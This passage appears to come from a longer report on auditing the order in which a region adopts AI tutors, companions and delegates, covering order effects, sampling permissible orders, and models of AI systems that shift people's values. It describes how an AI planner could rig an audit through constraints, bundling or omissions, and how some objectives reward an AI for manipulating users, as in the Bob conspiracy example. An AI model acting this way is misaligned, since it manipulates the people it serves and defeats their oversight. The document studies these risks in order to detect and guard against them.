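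Changing the stories had a clearer effect than changing their order. Of the philosophers who had read Drop, 32% said that harming someone in a personal, face-to-face way was morally better than doing it less personally, compared with 22% of those who had read Push. So the principles people endorse can shift too. They may shift less than judgements about particular cases, which would be a reason to ask residents about both, but there is little evidence for this.

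### Gradual and abrupt change

A planner that can choose the order of changes can probably also choose how finely to divide each one. Experiments don't consistently support the common belief that people will accept in small steps what they would refuse all at once.

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, had 76 people look at pictures of a jar of pennies and approve or reject an estimate of how much money it held. The jar always contained about $10. Participants earned more for approving higher estimates but risked a fine if a spot check caught them. For half of them, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round to $14. The others saw accurate estimates for ten rounds and then a jump to $14. From that point, both groups saw the same inflated estimates, and the reported approval rates were 52% after the gradual rise and 24% after the jump.

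An auditor should give the 52% and 24% no weight. In February 2025, Max Bazerman wrote on Many Co-Authors, a site where researchers report where the data in their joint papers came from, that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper. The replication did not confirm the result, and he no longer stands by the paper's claims. The site also records that he never had access to the raw data for any of the paper's four studies.

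Some bribery experiments found the opposite pattern. Scientific American's *Leaping into Corruption* describes a design in which participants played company bosses competing for public contracts. Some could first invite the official to a banquet, which would win them half of any later ties, and then offer an expenses-paid trip to Paris, which would win them all. Others could only offer the trip. Across four experiments, people were more likely to commit the serious bribery when they could go straight to it, and the size of the payoffs did not explain the difference.

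A third experiment favours the gradual route again. Welsh and colleagues had 73 students solve maths problems for money (Association for Psychological Science, *The Slippery-Slope Effect*). Some could earn $2.50 for each correct answer throughout. Others earned nothing for two rounds and then $2.50, and the rest started at 25 cents and could earn more each round. Misconduct grew more when the temptation rose gradually. The study is small, though, and it concerns people's own cheating, whereas residents voting on a plan are judging what someone else proposes.

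Small steps might also work against a planner, because each one gives people another chance to refuse. If a plan needs three votes and each has an independent 80% chance of passing, all three pass only about half the time. In the invented scores above, going slowly helped because years of living with companions changed what residents wanted before the next vote. The rounds of a laboratory game are minutes apart at most, so people have time to get used to a number but hardly any time to acquire new values. An auditor therefore can't learn much from these experiments about whether a slow plan would win over a region.

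### How large the effects are and how long they last

A modest effect could decide a vote when the public is evenly divided. The shifts in the boxcar ratings ranged from 0.18 standard deviations for Push to 0.62 for Switch. If opinions on delegates followed a bell curve centred on the line between yes and no, shifts of those sizes would turn an even vote into a majority of 57% or 73%. This is only an illustration, since nobody knows whether a shift in ratings of imaginary deaths predicts the size of a shift in a real vote.

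The 2026 experiment by Rahman and colleagues comes closer to measuring values themselves. People who chatted with a language model temporarily shifted towards personal values by about 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, compared with people who only read. Most of the shift came from greater weight on self-enhancement, the group of values that includes achievement and power, and people did not report a comparable fall in concern for others. The whole session typically took less than half an hour, so the shift must have faded within minutes.

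How favourably people rated the model did not detectably predict how far they had moved, so asking residents whether they like or trust their companions may be a poor way to find out whose values have changed. One difference did not appear until the third round, and an auditor who looked only at averages would have missed it. The people who had chatted varied less than the readers in how strongly they favoured some values over others, although there was no sign that they had converged on the same ranking.

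The effects of deliberate attempts at influence seem to last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which five minutes with a chatbot instructed to shift moral judgements changed them for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. They also cite a 30-minute exercise aimed directly at people's values, whose effects researchers could still detect four weeks later. Four weeks is still short compared with a plan that takes a couple of decades.

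In all these experiments, the influence stopped and the researchers watched its effect wear off, whereas residents who adopt companions will still be living with them when the vote on delegates comes. If von Weizsäcker is right, the residents' values will keep moving towards the ones that companions induce, and the shift will last as long as the companions do. Ten-minute experiments could then badly understate how much an early change affects a later vote.

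After the last change, however, his account implies that residents who reached the same endpoint by different orders should gradually come to hold the same values, because induced preferences depend on the situation people live in. In one version of his model, preferences move towards their new resting point at a rate α times the remaining distance. If two populations reach the endpoint with a gap d between their values, the gap after t years is de^(−αt). With α at 0.14, it halves roughly every five years, and about a sixteenth is left after twenty. He allows that preferences may instead settle at different points depending on where they began, in which case the gap need not close.

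Nobody appears to have followed people through the same large changes in different orders for long enough to measure α, and any figure for AI companions or delegates would be a guess. The timing of the audit still matters, because a vote on delegates can be decided while the companions' effect is strongest, and the delegates stay in place after the two populations' values have drifted back together. An auditor who surveyed only the finished region twenty years later might find that residents endorsed it equally after every order, and miss that most of those orders would have failed at the first vote.

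## Dividing the plan into changes and choosing which orders to compare

Before comparing orders, an auditor needs to list the plan's changes and record which must come before others. Something counts as one change if a region could adopt it without the rest of the plan and residents could vote on it separately. AI tutors pass this test, but "modernising public life with AI" fails because it covers tutors, companions and delegates.

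The record usually fixes the order of some pairs of changes and leaves the rest open, which makes it a partial order. Bäckström (2011), in *Computational Aspects of Reordering Plans*, describes a toy car factory that has to pressurise an air container before inflating the tyres, and inflate the tyres before mounting the wheels, but can move the wheels to the workstation before or after pressurising the container. Bäckström counts a partly ordered plan as valid only if every complete order it allows would work. The region's permissible orders should meet the same standard.

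### Counting permissible orders

Suppose the region's plan also includes the common file on residents (F) from the earlier example, and that delegates need it to know whose votes they are casting. Four changes have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. The file comes before the delegates in half of them, so 12 are permissible.

*Modeling and designs for constrained order-of-addition experiments* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows with two small cases that the number of orders a second constraint removes depends on which changes it links. If tutors must also come before companions, 6 orders remain. If instead the file must come before both companions and delegates, 8 remain. Without constraints, six changes have 720 orders and ten have 3,628,800. Fixed phases reduce the number much further. If the six changes come in three phases of two, only 8 orders remain.

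The possible orders of a larger plan are easiest to count by working backwards from the last change. In the four-change plan, the last change can be the delegates, the tutors or the companions, but not the file, which must come before the delegates. If the delegates come last, the other three changes can come in any of 6 orders. If the tutors or the companions come last, the file must still precede the delegates, which leaves 3 orders in each case. The total is 6 + 3 + 3 = 12.

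A computer can repeat this calculation for every subset of the changes. *Counting Linear Extensions Faster than 2ⁿ* (Oka, 2026) states that the standard method takes time proportional to n2ⁿ for n changes (a "linear extension" is a permissible order). For twenty changes, n2ⁿ is about 21 million, which is easy for a computer. Estimating what residents would value after each order takes more work, so the auditor needs to choose the orders carefully.

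### Every order, or a random sample

With only 12 orders, the auditor can compare them all. Researchers can do this with real people when the steps are small enough, as with questions in a test. Chen and colleagues analysed an online intelligence test with six questions and 24 permissible orders, in which each of 66 participants got one order at random. Scores tended to be higher when question 1 came before question 2 and when question 6 came before question 4. An auditor can't put 24 regions through 24 different orders of changes, but the analysis could still be useful. It estimated one effect for each pair of questions that could come in either order, so it needed 7 numbers rather than a separate average for each of the 24 orders. However, it assumed that each pair's effect was the same wherever the other questions fell.

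When there are too many orders to compare, the auditor can draw some at random. Suppose residents would reject the endpoint after 5% of the permissible orders. The chance that n randomly drawn orders all miss the problem is 0.95ⁿ, so the auditor needs 59 orders for a 95% chance of seeing at least one rejection. If only 1% of orders end in rejection, the auditor needs 299 for the same chance. These sample sizes don't depend on how many permissible orders there are, so they are the same for thirty changes as for ten.

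If residents endorse the endpoint after all 59 orders, the auditor can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of orders end in rejection. With ten free changes, there could still be more than 180,000 such orders. This also assumes that the auditor gets each verdict right, which is optimistic.

The sample must give every permissible order the same chance. Building each order from the front, by choosing at random among the changes that could come next, doesn't do this. In the four-change plan, the first change could be T, C or F, so this method puts the file first a third of the time, although it comes first in half of the permissible orders (6 of 12). The auditor can instead shuffle all four changes and discard any order that breaks the constraint. With many constraints, nearly every shuffle would fail, but *An optimal (ε, δ)-approximation scheme for the mean of random variables* (2017) cites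 a method that draws evenly from the permissible orders in time that grows roughly as n³ ln n, where n is the number of changes.

Software testers have a similar problem with tests that pass in one order and fail in another. *Detecting and Evaluating Order-Dependent Flaky Tests in JavaScript* (2025) explains that this can happen when tests share state and one test alters something another relies on, much as companions might alter the values residents use to judge delegates. *On the Use of Mutation in Injecting Test Order-Dependency* (2021) reports that random orders have been better at exposing such tests than reversing the order, though they can still miss some.

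A carefully chosen set of orders can guarantee that every possible relative order of any three or four changes is included. NIST's *Testing Event Sequences*, a page from the US standards agency, gives 14 orders of ten events that do this for any three events. Suppose residents reject the endpoint whenever delegates come after companions but before tutors. At least one of the 14 orders will have that pattern. For any four events, 72 orders are enough, while 59 random orders have about a 92% chance of including any particular pattern of four changes.

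One order and its reverse cover every pattern of two changes, but an auditor should also test longer patterns. In *Combinatorial Methods for Event Sequence Testing*, Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues (2012) tested a system in which an operator starts a computer, opens a program, runs a scan and connects five devices. They found several errors that no pair of events could explain. They also had to repair six of their 12 original test orders because those orders put the scan before opening the program. An auditor who applies a ready-made set of orders to a plan with constraints will have to make similar repairs, then check that the repaired set still covers every pattern the constraints allow.

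### Swapping neighbouring changes

The auditor could instead start from the planner's own order and swap neighbouring changes. For CTG, this gives TCG and CGT.

The idea comes from computer science. When several programs run at once, their steps can interleave in so many ways that checking them all would take too long. *Ten Years of Partial Order Reduction* (Peled) describes methods proposed to save time and memory in such checks, many of which rely on steps whose order makes no difference. *Unfolding-based Partial Order Reduction* (Rodríguez, Sousa and colleagues, 2015) defines two steps as commuting at a state if neither makes the other possible or impossible, and if doing both leads to the same state in either order. If two steps commute at every state the system can reach, swapping them when they are adjacent never affects the result, so only one of the two orders needs checking.

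For the region, the state has to include what residents value as well as which institutions exist. Swapping neighbouring changes can turn any permissible order into any other. So if every pair of changes that could come in either order commuted at every reachable state, all permissible orders would lead to the same endpoint and values. With ten free changes, the auditor would have to check 45 pairs, each with every combination of the other eight changes already in place. That is 45 × 2⁸ = 11,520 checks, which is far fewer than the 3,628,800 possible orders but still a lot.

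It is tempting to check only the swaps around the planned order, but these can miss a serious problem. Here are some invented verdicts for the region's original three changes:

| Order | Residents' verdict on the endpoint | Compared? |
|---|---|---|
| CTG | endorse | planner's order |
| TCG | endorse | yes, swaps C and T |
| CGT | endorse | yes, swaps T and G |
| TGC | endorse | no |
| GTC | reject | no |
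| GCT | reject | no |

Residents reject the endpoint whenever delegates come first, which happens in a third of the orders, but neither neighbouring swap puts delegates first. The order of companions and delegates affects the verdict if both come before tutors, but not if both come after. *Defining conditional independence using collapses* makes the same point about software, where two operations can be independent in one context and dependent in another. A planner with information that auditors checked only neighbouring swaps could search for an order whose neighbours all pass.

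For ten free changes, the options compare as follows:

| Method | Comparisons | What agreement would show |
|---|---|---|
| Every order | 3,628,800 orders | Order doesn't affect the verdict |
| Every pair at every reachable state | 11,520 checks | Order doesn't affect the verdict |
| Random sample | 59 orders | Probably fewer than 5% of orders end in rejection |
| Swaps around the planner's order | 9 swaps | The planner's order and its nine neighbours give the same verdict |

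The auditor should probably compare every permissible order if there are a few dozen or fewer. For a larger plan, a reasonable compromise is to compare a random sample of orders, plus those made by swapping two neighbouring changes. The swaps take little work to test, and if one reverses the verdict, the auditor has learned that a small change to the schedule would have lost residents' approval.

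### Keeping the changes the same

Reordering the changes can easily alter other things about them, and timing is the hardest to hold fixed. Suppose the planner would introduce companions in year 0, tutors in year 5 and delegates in year 15. For the order GTC, the auditor can keep the same dates and introduce delegates in year 0, tutors in year 5 and companions in year 15. Keeping the same wait after each change would be harder, because delegates come last in the planner's order and its timetable has no wait after them.

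Even with the same dates, residents in year 20 will have had companions for twenty years under CTG and five under GTC. No timetable can remove this difference, because an earlier change will always have been in place longer. The auditor can check whether the difference matters by also estimating residents' verdicts for year 40, when they would have had companions for forty years under CTG and twenty-five under GTC.

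Each change should also keep the same description and public justification in every order. An "AI delegate" in one order shouldn't become "your companion's vote" in another. The rollout should stay the same too, because if companions reach teenagers first in one order and pensioners first in another, a difference in final values may come from who got them first rather than from the order of the changes.

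To check that the physical endpoint is also the same, the auditor can write out the final rules, costs and coverage for each order and show them, without saying which order produced which, to people who run schools or elections. If these people can tell the orders apart, the endpoints probably differ in some practical way, such as the rules for tutors. The auditor can then ask for a plan that fixes those rules in advance, or leave the affected orders out of the comparison and report that they lead to a different endpoint.

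### How a planner could rig the comparison

A planner that supplies the constraints can use them to exclude orders that would count against it. Suppose it requires companions to come before delegates. That excludes both orders that end in rejection and leaves only CTG, CGT and TCG. Residents in the table above endorse the endpoint after all three.

The auditor should therefore ask for a practical reason for each constraint. *Execution Flexibility in Automated Planning* (Islam, Noor and colleagues, 2026) lists three reasons that planning software can use. The earlier step may supply something the later one needs, as the file does for the delegates. The later step may remove something the earlier one needs. Or the earlier step may remove something that the later one supplies to a third step. If none of these applies, the software can drop the constraint.

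Orders that introduce delegates before companions should stay in the comparison, even if the auditor expects that residents won't accept delegates until they have companions. That expectation may well be right, but it is a prediction about people's values, and treating it as a constraint would assume the answer to the question the audit is testing. The auditor should instead note where residents would have refused to go on.

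The fact that two changes can't happen at the same time also doesn't settle which must come first. A chassis in Bäckström's factory can be in only one place, so the factory can't mount the wheels and the top at once. But it can mount either first, and the fastest schedule for the whole car took 25 units of time with the wheels first and 16 with the top first. The auditor should therefore ask whether the order in each constraint could be reversed. Dropping the constraints one at a time will show which ones hide rejections, and the people who would have to carry out the changes should review those.

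The planner could also bundle changes. If it presents delegates as a feature of the companions, the plan has two changes and two orders, and delegates can never come first on their own. An auditor can spot a bundle by looking for items whose parts could have separate dates, budgets or votes.

Some bundles are useful, though. Suppose the region has to suspend a privacy law to install the tutors, then restore it, and do the same for the companions. If the plan lists each step separately, the first restoration has to come before the second suspension, so the tutors seem to have to come first. If suspending the law, installing the technology and restoring the law form a single block, either block can go first. Islam and colleagues compared several methods on 3,345 plans and found that grouping steps into blocks raised the average share of pairs with no required order from about 25% to 34%. Methods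 that tried to minimise the constraints without grouping steps barely improved on 25%, partly because they failed on many plans. An auditor should therefore try both coarser and finer divisions of the plan.

Dividing a plan very finely can make a problem look smaller than it is. Delegates come first in a third of the orders of T, C and G, and those orders end in rejection. If the planner splits the tutors into ten separate changes, one for each school year, delegates come first in only a twelfth of the orders. The share that end in rejection falls from 33% to 8%, although residents' views haven't changed. The auditor should therefore report which patterns lead to rejection as well as how many orders do.

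Comparing different orders cannot show whether the planner has steered people through its choice of which changes to include. Suppose the plan includes a free AI helper for every new parent, which makes people warmer towards AI wherever it falls in the sequence. Residents may then endorse the endpoint after every order, and the plan would pass the audit. The planner could get a similar result by leaving out a guaranteed place at a human-taught school, which might have kept some residents sceptical. Bäckström's methods have the same limitation, because they take the set of actions as given and only rearrange it.

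The auditor can also test for additions by removing one item at a time and estimating how the endpoint and residents' approval would change. If the region would end up almost the same without the parents' helper, but far fewer residents would approve, the planner may have included the helper for its effect on their values. Omissions are harder to find because somebody has to think of what is missing.

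The planner can draft the list but shouldn't decide the final version. School and election officials can check the constraints. Opponents of the plan are probably the best people to look for bundles and omissions, since they have the strongest motive. The auditor should then publish the list, the constraints and the chosen orders before anybody estimates how residents would judge the endpoint. Otherwise anyone with a say in the list, including the auditor, could keep redividing the plan until the orders produced the result they wanted.

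## Choosing whose values judge the endpoint

An order audit tests whether people would still endorse the endpoint if the changes had come in a different order. Since their values may change along the way, the test has no definite result until the auditor chooses which values to judge the endpoint by.

The auditor could judge the endpoint by the values the region's residents hold now, before the first change. Views shift over twenty years anyway, so the auditor could instead use the values residents would hold by then if the region dropped the plan. The auditor could also use the values that the planner's own order, CTG, would produce, or those that each of the other five orders would produce. The strictest choice is to require that the endpoint be acceptable under all of these sets of values.

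Present values are the only ones the auditor can survey directly, and they belong to the people who have to decide. But they leave out everyone born after the plan starts, which by year 20 will include nearly every child in school. *Deflecting the Value Compass* found short-lived shifts in values after chatbot conversations, which suggests that present values are also easy to disturb. The auditor should therefore survey residents before they discuss the plan with an AI system.

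Later values are not necessarily better informed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes participants who took fewer features of each scenario into account in later sessions, and offers two readings of this. They may have stopped weighing everything in front of them, in which case an AI system should perhaps keep to their earlier judgements, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case it should follow the later ones.

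### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a mathematical model of this problem. It extends the Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts step by step and collects a reward at each step. Their version, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, has five parts, ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

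- S is the set of possible states of the world.
- Θ is the set of a person's possible cognitive states, which include preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they evaluate what the AI does.
- A is the set of actions open to the AI.
- T gives the chances of each next state of the world and each next cognitive state, given the current ones and the AI's action.
- R_θ is the reward function of a person in cognitive state θ.

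A person in one cognitive state can also score events that happen while they are in another. For instance, someone sober can have a view about what should happen to them when drunk.

In the main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing lets him return to his natural state. Natural Bob gives each step of inaction 10 points and each step of conspiracy content −100. Influenced Bob gives them −100 and 100. Over three steps, starting from natural Bob, the totals are:

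| What the AI does | By natural Bob's values | By influenced Bob's values | By the values Bob holds at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never shows the content | 30 | −300 | 30 |
| Always shows it | −300 | 300 | 100 |

In the last column, the first showing loses 100 points because Bob still dislikes it, and the next two earn 100 each. Over two steps, influencing him would earn 0 points and leaving him alone would earn 20, so influencing him scores higher only from the third step.

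Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by every set of values the person could come to have. Bob's situation is ambiguous because natural Bob wants the AI never to show the content, while influenced Bob wants the AI always to show it.

Most readers will probably side with natural Bob. Carroll and colleagues give a second example with exactly the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana doesn't want to be nudged, but energised Diana wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Here readers may be inclined to side with the changed person, although the nudges may be paternalistic.

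Any rule based only on the scores has to treat Bob and Diana alike. Even an auditor with perfect figures for how each population judges each order would still need to know how people came by their values. The auditor could start by asking, as Ammann does, whether people could slow, stop or redirect the process.

### Eight objectives and their failures

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, each of which specifies whose values the AI should try to satisfy. An objective is a rule for choosing what to do, whereas an audit judges a plan that somebody has already proposed, so they match the auditor's candidates only roughly:

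| Whose values count | Objective | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Those people hold now | Initial reward | Can lock in present values, or lead people into lives they come to dislike |
| Those they would hold without the plan | Natural shifts reward | Gives up on helping people's values improve beyond that, and can still favour unwanted influence |
| Those held at each moment, if the plan leaves the course of people's values unchanged | Constrained real-time reward | Often allows only inaction |
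| Those the planner's order produces by the end | Final reward | Rewards the planner for changing people |
| Those held at each moment along the order | Real-time reward | Can reward influence if the plan is long enough |
| Those held now, looking one step ahead | Myopic reward | Misses later costs |
| One set chosen as correct, such as those another order produces | Privileged reward | Somebody has to choose it |
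| All that people could come to hold | ParetoUD | May allow only inaction |

Judging the endpoint by present values fails in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, although he dislikes the life once he has it. Using the values he would have had without the AI gives the same result, because he would have kept the ambition. Fulfilling the dearest wish of a region's residents could likewise make them miserable.

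Final values have the opposite problem. An AI that optimizes only for Bob's final judgement will influence him even if it has only a single step, because his earlier objections don't count. Step consent is closest to the myopic objective, at least if residents judge each change without looking further ahead. Clickbait shows the risk of that objective. People click on it because it appeals to them at the time, then lose faith in the recommendations.

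Over a twenty-year plan, counting everyone's satisfaction at the time they feel it can favor changing people's values, even though this way of counting seems fairer. Carroll and colleagues prove this for cases with two possible sets of values and a change that can't be undone. If average satisfaction after the change would be higher than the best average without it, then over a long enough period the AI does best by causing the change.

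Such an AI may even do something that the person would reject by either set of values. In another of the paper's examples, someone scores inaction 5 and influence 0 by their original values, and inaction 25 and influence 20 by their altered values. They prefer inaction in both cases. Yet over three steps, inaction totals 15, while influencing them twice and then stopping totals 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. An auditor should therefore compare how each population ranks the options rather than add up satisfaction scores across populations.

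Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either tend to allow unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their examples are small and hand-made, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often. These failures occur even though the model assumes that everyone's values, and how those values change, are already known, so better forecasts of what residents will want would not solve the problem.

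### Plans that every set of values prefers to inaction

The most cautious of the eight, ParetoUD, rests on a condition called unambiguous desirability. A policy π meets it if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ in Θ,

where π₀ is inaction and EU_θ(π) is the total reward that someone in cognitive state θ would expect from π. In other words, the policy must be at least as good as doing nothing by every set of values the person could come to have. ParetoUD then discards any policy that another qualifying policy beats by some values and at least equals by all the rest.

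A policy qualifies only if it is at least as good as inaction by every set of values, so inaction always qualifies. By natural Bob's values, each showing of the content scores 110 points lower than doing nothing, so no policy that ever shows it can qualify. Influenced Bob thinks inaction is terrible, but that doesn't make those policies qualify. Whenever inaction is the single best option by even one set of values, no other policy qualifies.

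The region could easily end up in this position. In the invented scores used earlier for companions and delegates, residents at the start gave the full package 3 and their existing life 5, which is enough to block the package, even though people who had lived with it would give it 9 and their old life 2.

The condition can still permit action. Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The Taylor who would become a cook and the Taylor who would become a teacher disagree about which career is better, but both agree with the undecided Taylor that staying stuck is worst. The condition therefore permits an AI to encourage either career, but doesn't determine which. Similarly, two orders of the region's changes could both satisfy the condition.

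Kanwal and Tran object that in real cases the condition would often recommend inaction. That objection seems right, but they mistakenly explain it by saying that inaction leaves people's values unchanged. In the model, values can keep changing without the AI, and inaction meets the condition only because it is compared with itself. This matters in the region, where "no plan" might still mean twenty years of companies selling AI companions to anyone who wants one. The auditor has to describe that alternative in some detail before asking anybody to compare the plan with it.

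The auditor also has to limit whose veto counts. Carroll and colleagues include every cognitive state that some policy could bring about, so if a planner could turn residents into fanatics who hated every reform, those fanatics could veto every reform. For an order audit, a sensible set would be people's present values, the values they would hold without the plan, and the values each permissible order would produce. A plan that is better than inaction by all of these values has very strong support. If it is worse by one of them, the auditor should find out why before treating that as decisive.

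### Why people's approval of their own order is not enough

In own-order judgement, people judge the endpoint of the order they lived through. This is attractive because they know what the endpoint is like and nobody has to tell them what they ought to want.

The same idea appears in the debate about nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them. Pettigrew (2022) explains in *Nudging for changing selves* that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler proposed judging a nudge by whether it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". L. A. Paul and Sunstein later objected that if a nudge leads to an experience that changes someone's values, the person may approve of it afterwards only because of that change. According to Carroll and colleagues, Pettigrew's answer is to ask for approval both before and after the nudge. They describe unambiguous desirability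 as a generalisation of his test to plans with many steps.

Own-order judgement could make an audit almost worthless if preferences are adaptive. Suppose residents come to favour whatever order they live through. All six populations would then approve of the endpoint, and the audit would show perfect agreement. It would show the same for any endpoint people can get used to, including a bad one.

Some recent tests of AI influence have a similar weakness. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how AI use can disempower people, includes instructions for spotting conversations in which an AI has distorted a user's values. The signs include a user feeling that the AI talked them into a moral position, or resenting having deferred to it. Regret counts only if the user connects it to the AI. This is a reasonable way to avoid false alarms, but it will miss anyone who has fully adopted the new values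 and is happy with them.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) warns that users might not be aware they are being influenced. If the residents don't complain, that is therefore only weak evidence that nobody steered them.

### The cross-judgement table

To deal with this, the auditor can ask people shaped by each order to judge the other order too. Comparing CTG with GTC takes four judgements:

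| Who judges | Path and endpoint of CTG | Path and endpoint of GTC |
|---|---|---|
| People shaped by CTG | Own-order judgement | Cross-judgement |
| People shaped by GTC | Cross-judgement | Own-order judgement |

The auditor needs to ask people about the path and the endpoint separately. If the two endpoints are the same, people who don't know which order produced which should judge them the same way. If their judgments differ, the auditor has probably missed a difference between the endpoints. Once people know the paths, they may reasonably prefer one order to the other, for example because delegates made serious mistakes in their first years under GTC.

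The auditor then asks for an overall verdict on each order, compared with having no plan. Four patterns are especially informative:

| People shaped by CTG approve of | People shaped by GTC approve of | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Both orders | Both orders | Approval doesn't depend on which of the two orders people lived through |
| CTG only | GTC only | People have probably adapted to their own order |
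| CTG only | CTG only | CTG has support that doesn't depend on having lived through it |
| GTC only | CTG only | Each population regrets its own order |

If both populations approve of both orders, the plan has done well. But both have lived with tutors, companions and delegates, and those changes may have won everyone over whatever their order. The auditor can check this by adding rows for present values and for the values people would hold without the plan. Judging all six orders by the resulting eight sets of values takes 48 judgements, only six of which are own-order.

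If each population approves only of its own order, an auditor who asks each one only about that order will report unanimous approval. Bob's case fits this pattern because each version of him wants the treatment that produced him. Diana's case fits it too, so the table can't show which population to believe. The table also doesn't show that the planner chose the order for this effect.

Agreement on CTG is more reassuring, especially when it comes from people shaped by GTC. They may prefer CTG because GTC was harder on them, which would be a good reason for the planner to avoid GTC. But if both populations preferred GTC and the planner had proposed CTG, that proposal would need a justification.

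The last pattern resembles the case of Derek, who longs to be a poet until he becomes one. Each population has experienced the drawbacks of its own path but knows the other path only from a description. The auditor should ask what people envy about the other path, because they may be imagining it without its drawbacks.

In cross-judgement, people judge an order they never lived through, so they may not understand what it was like, just as today's residents may not understand life with AI delegates. Own-order judges are better informed, but living through the order may have biased them towards it. Neither kind of judgement can replace the other, so an auditor should publish both.

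### Majorities, minorities and vetoes

So far each population has had a single verdict, as if everyone in it agreed. Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could cover a group if its reward function stood for the group's combined preferences. The method of combining them can hide an effect of order, though. Suppose a quarter of the region's residents are over 65 when the plan starts, and approval of the endpoint is as follows:

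| Order | Over 65 at the start | Everyone else | All residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTG | 15% | 75% | 60% |
| GTC | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The order determines whether most of the older residents accept the result, but an auditor who looked only at the overall majority would conclude that it made no difference. Auditors should define such groups by facts the plan can't alter, such as age at the start. "People who dislike AI companions" would be a poor choice of group, because the order may change who belongs to it.

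Requiring everyone to approve would protect minorities, but it would also block nearly everything. If each of 100,000 residents independently had a 99.99% chance of approving, the chance of unanimous approval would be about 1 in 22,000.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss several options between these extremes. They warn that if most people who judge an AI system's outputs are insensitive to some form of discrimination, a system trained on their majority view will almost certainly cause harm. One remedy is to give more weight to those the harm would affect most directly. Another is a veto limited to a particular claim, such as a copyright holder's right to refuse copying that most users would welcome. In the region, a majority of all residents might decide on the plan as a whole, while anyone could refuse to let an AI delegate vote for them. An auditor could then check whether each order has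 majority support overall and among those it affects most, and whether it respects the vetoes.

A planner may already combine people's preferences by a voting rule that nobody chose. Developers often train AI systems on comparisons made by many people, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that this is equivalent to using the Borda count, which gives options points by rank. Suppose 60 of 100 people rank three endpoints A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. With two points for first place and one for second, A gets 120 points and B gets 140, so B wins although 60 people prefer A. The auditor should therefore ask how the planner combined people's preferences when it predicted that they would approve.

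### Governing changes in values

Kanwal and Tran (2026) focus less on choosing the right set of values than on how values may change. They want an AI system to respect five constraints while it tries to improve people's lives. One is reflective endorsement, which requires that people not wish, at the end, that the system had taken some readily available alternative. This is own-order judgement again, since the people judging are those the system has shaped.

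The other four help make up for that. Besides limiting how far and how fast the system shifts people's preferences, Kanwal and Tran would stop it from increasing conflict between short-term wants and deeper values, or from making factual errors worse. They would also have it keep people's options open when it is unsure what they want. The last two could help an auditor whose cross-judgement table is split. If CTG's supporters believe something false about how delegates vote, or if CTG makes it much harder to go back, the auditor has a reason to discount their approval without taking GTC's side.

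Their limit on shifts can miss changes within a group because it compares people's average preferences under the system with the average under some baseline. If an order made half the region much keener on AI and the other half equally hostile to it, the average might not move. The choice of baseline is also open. Kanwal and Tran suggest that a human tutor might be a better baseline for an educational system than no intervention, and they accept that leaving people alone is a poor standard where their existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination.

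*Self++* (2026), a proposal for AI in virtual and augmented reality, would make the AI's influence visible so that individuals could control it through personal settings and communities could control it through shared governance. It would also simulate people's future selves to help them foresee trade-offs. The simulations might help residents judge an order they haven't lived through, but whoever builds them could make one future look more appealing than another.

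A more radical alternative is to stop relying on preferences. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, points out that an AI system can become very good at satisfying wants it helped to create. Ruan would instead judge the system by what it adds to people's lasting capabilities to flourish, including their health, agency and relationships, and would set minimum levels so that gains elsewhere can't make up for a shortfall. An auditor could use such measures as a check on approval. If residents endorse the endpoint after every order but have fewer close friends and less say over their lives, the auditor has reason to question their endorsement. Somebody still has to choose the capabilities and the minimum levels, and people shaped by different orders may disagree about those too.

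The planner should not make these choices, even if it can predict everyone's reactions. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that even if an AI could foresee every response to its own deployment, its decisions would lack legitimacy unless people could challenge them through recognised procedures. In the region, an elected council could hold public hearings and then decide whose values count and which groups get a veto, before anyone has seen the results. Residents could then contest the council's choices without knowing which order of changes those choices would favour.

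## Estimating what people would value under an order that never happened

If the region follows CTG, nobody can survey the residents it would have had under GTC. A full comparison of the six orders needs 48 judgements. A survey before the plan starts can supply only the six based on present values, so the auditor has to estimate the other 42.

Let V(s) be the values that a randomly chosen resident would hold in year 20 if the region followed order s. Let Y(s) be how far that resident would endorse the endpoint, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). The auditor estimates the distribution of V(s) for each order, then uses it to derive the distribution of Y(s). The effect of choosing CTG over GTC is the average of Y(CTG) minus the average of Y(GTC). For a cross-judgement, the auditor uses the values V(GTC) to judge the path and endpoint of CTG.

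Estimating how many residents would endorse the endpoint requires the spread of their values as well as the average. Suppose residents endorse the endpoint if their trust in AI, also scored from 0 to 1, is above 0.5, and trust follows a bell curve with an average of 0.55. If the standard deviation is 0.05, 84% of residents endorse the endpoint. If it is 0.2, only 60% do.

### Randomising the order

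The most direct evidence would come from randomly assigning people to receive the same things in different orders. Polls do something similar on a small scale. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) describes a September 1997 Gallup poll in which half the respondents judged Bill Clinton's honesty before Al Gore's, and the other half did the reverse. When Clinton came first, 50% called him honest and 60% called Gore honest. When Gore came first, 68% called him honest and 57% called Clinton honest. Gore's lead was therefore 18 points when each man was judged first, but 3 points when each was judged second.

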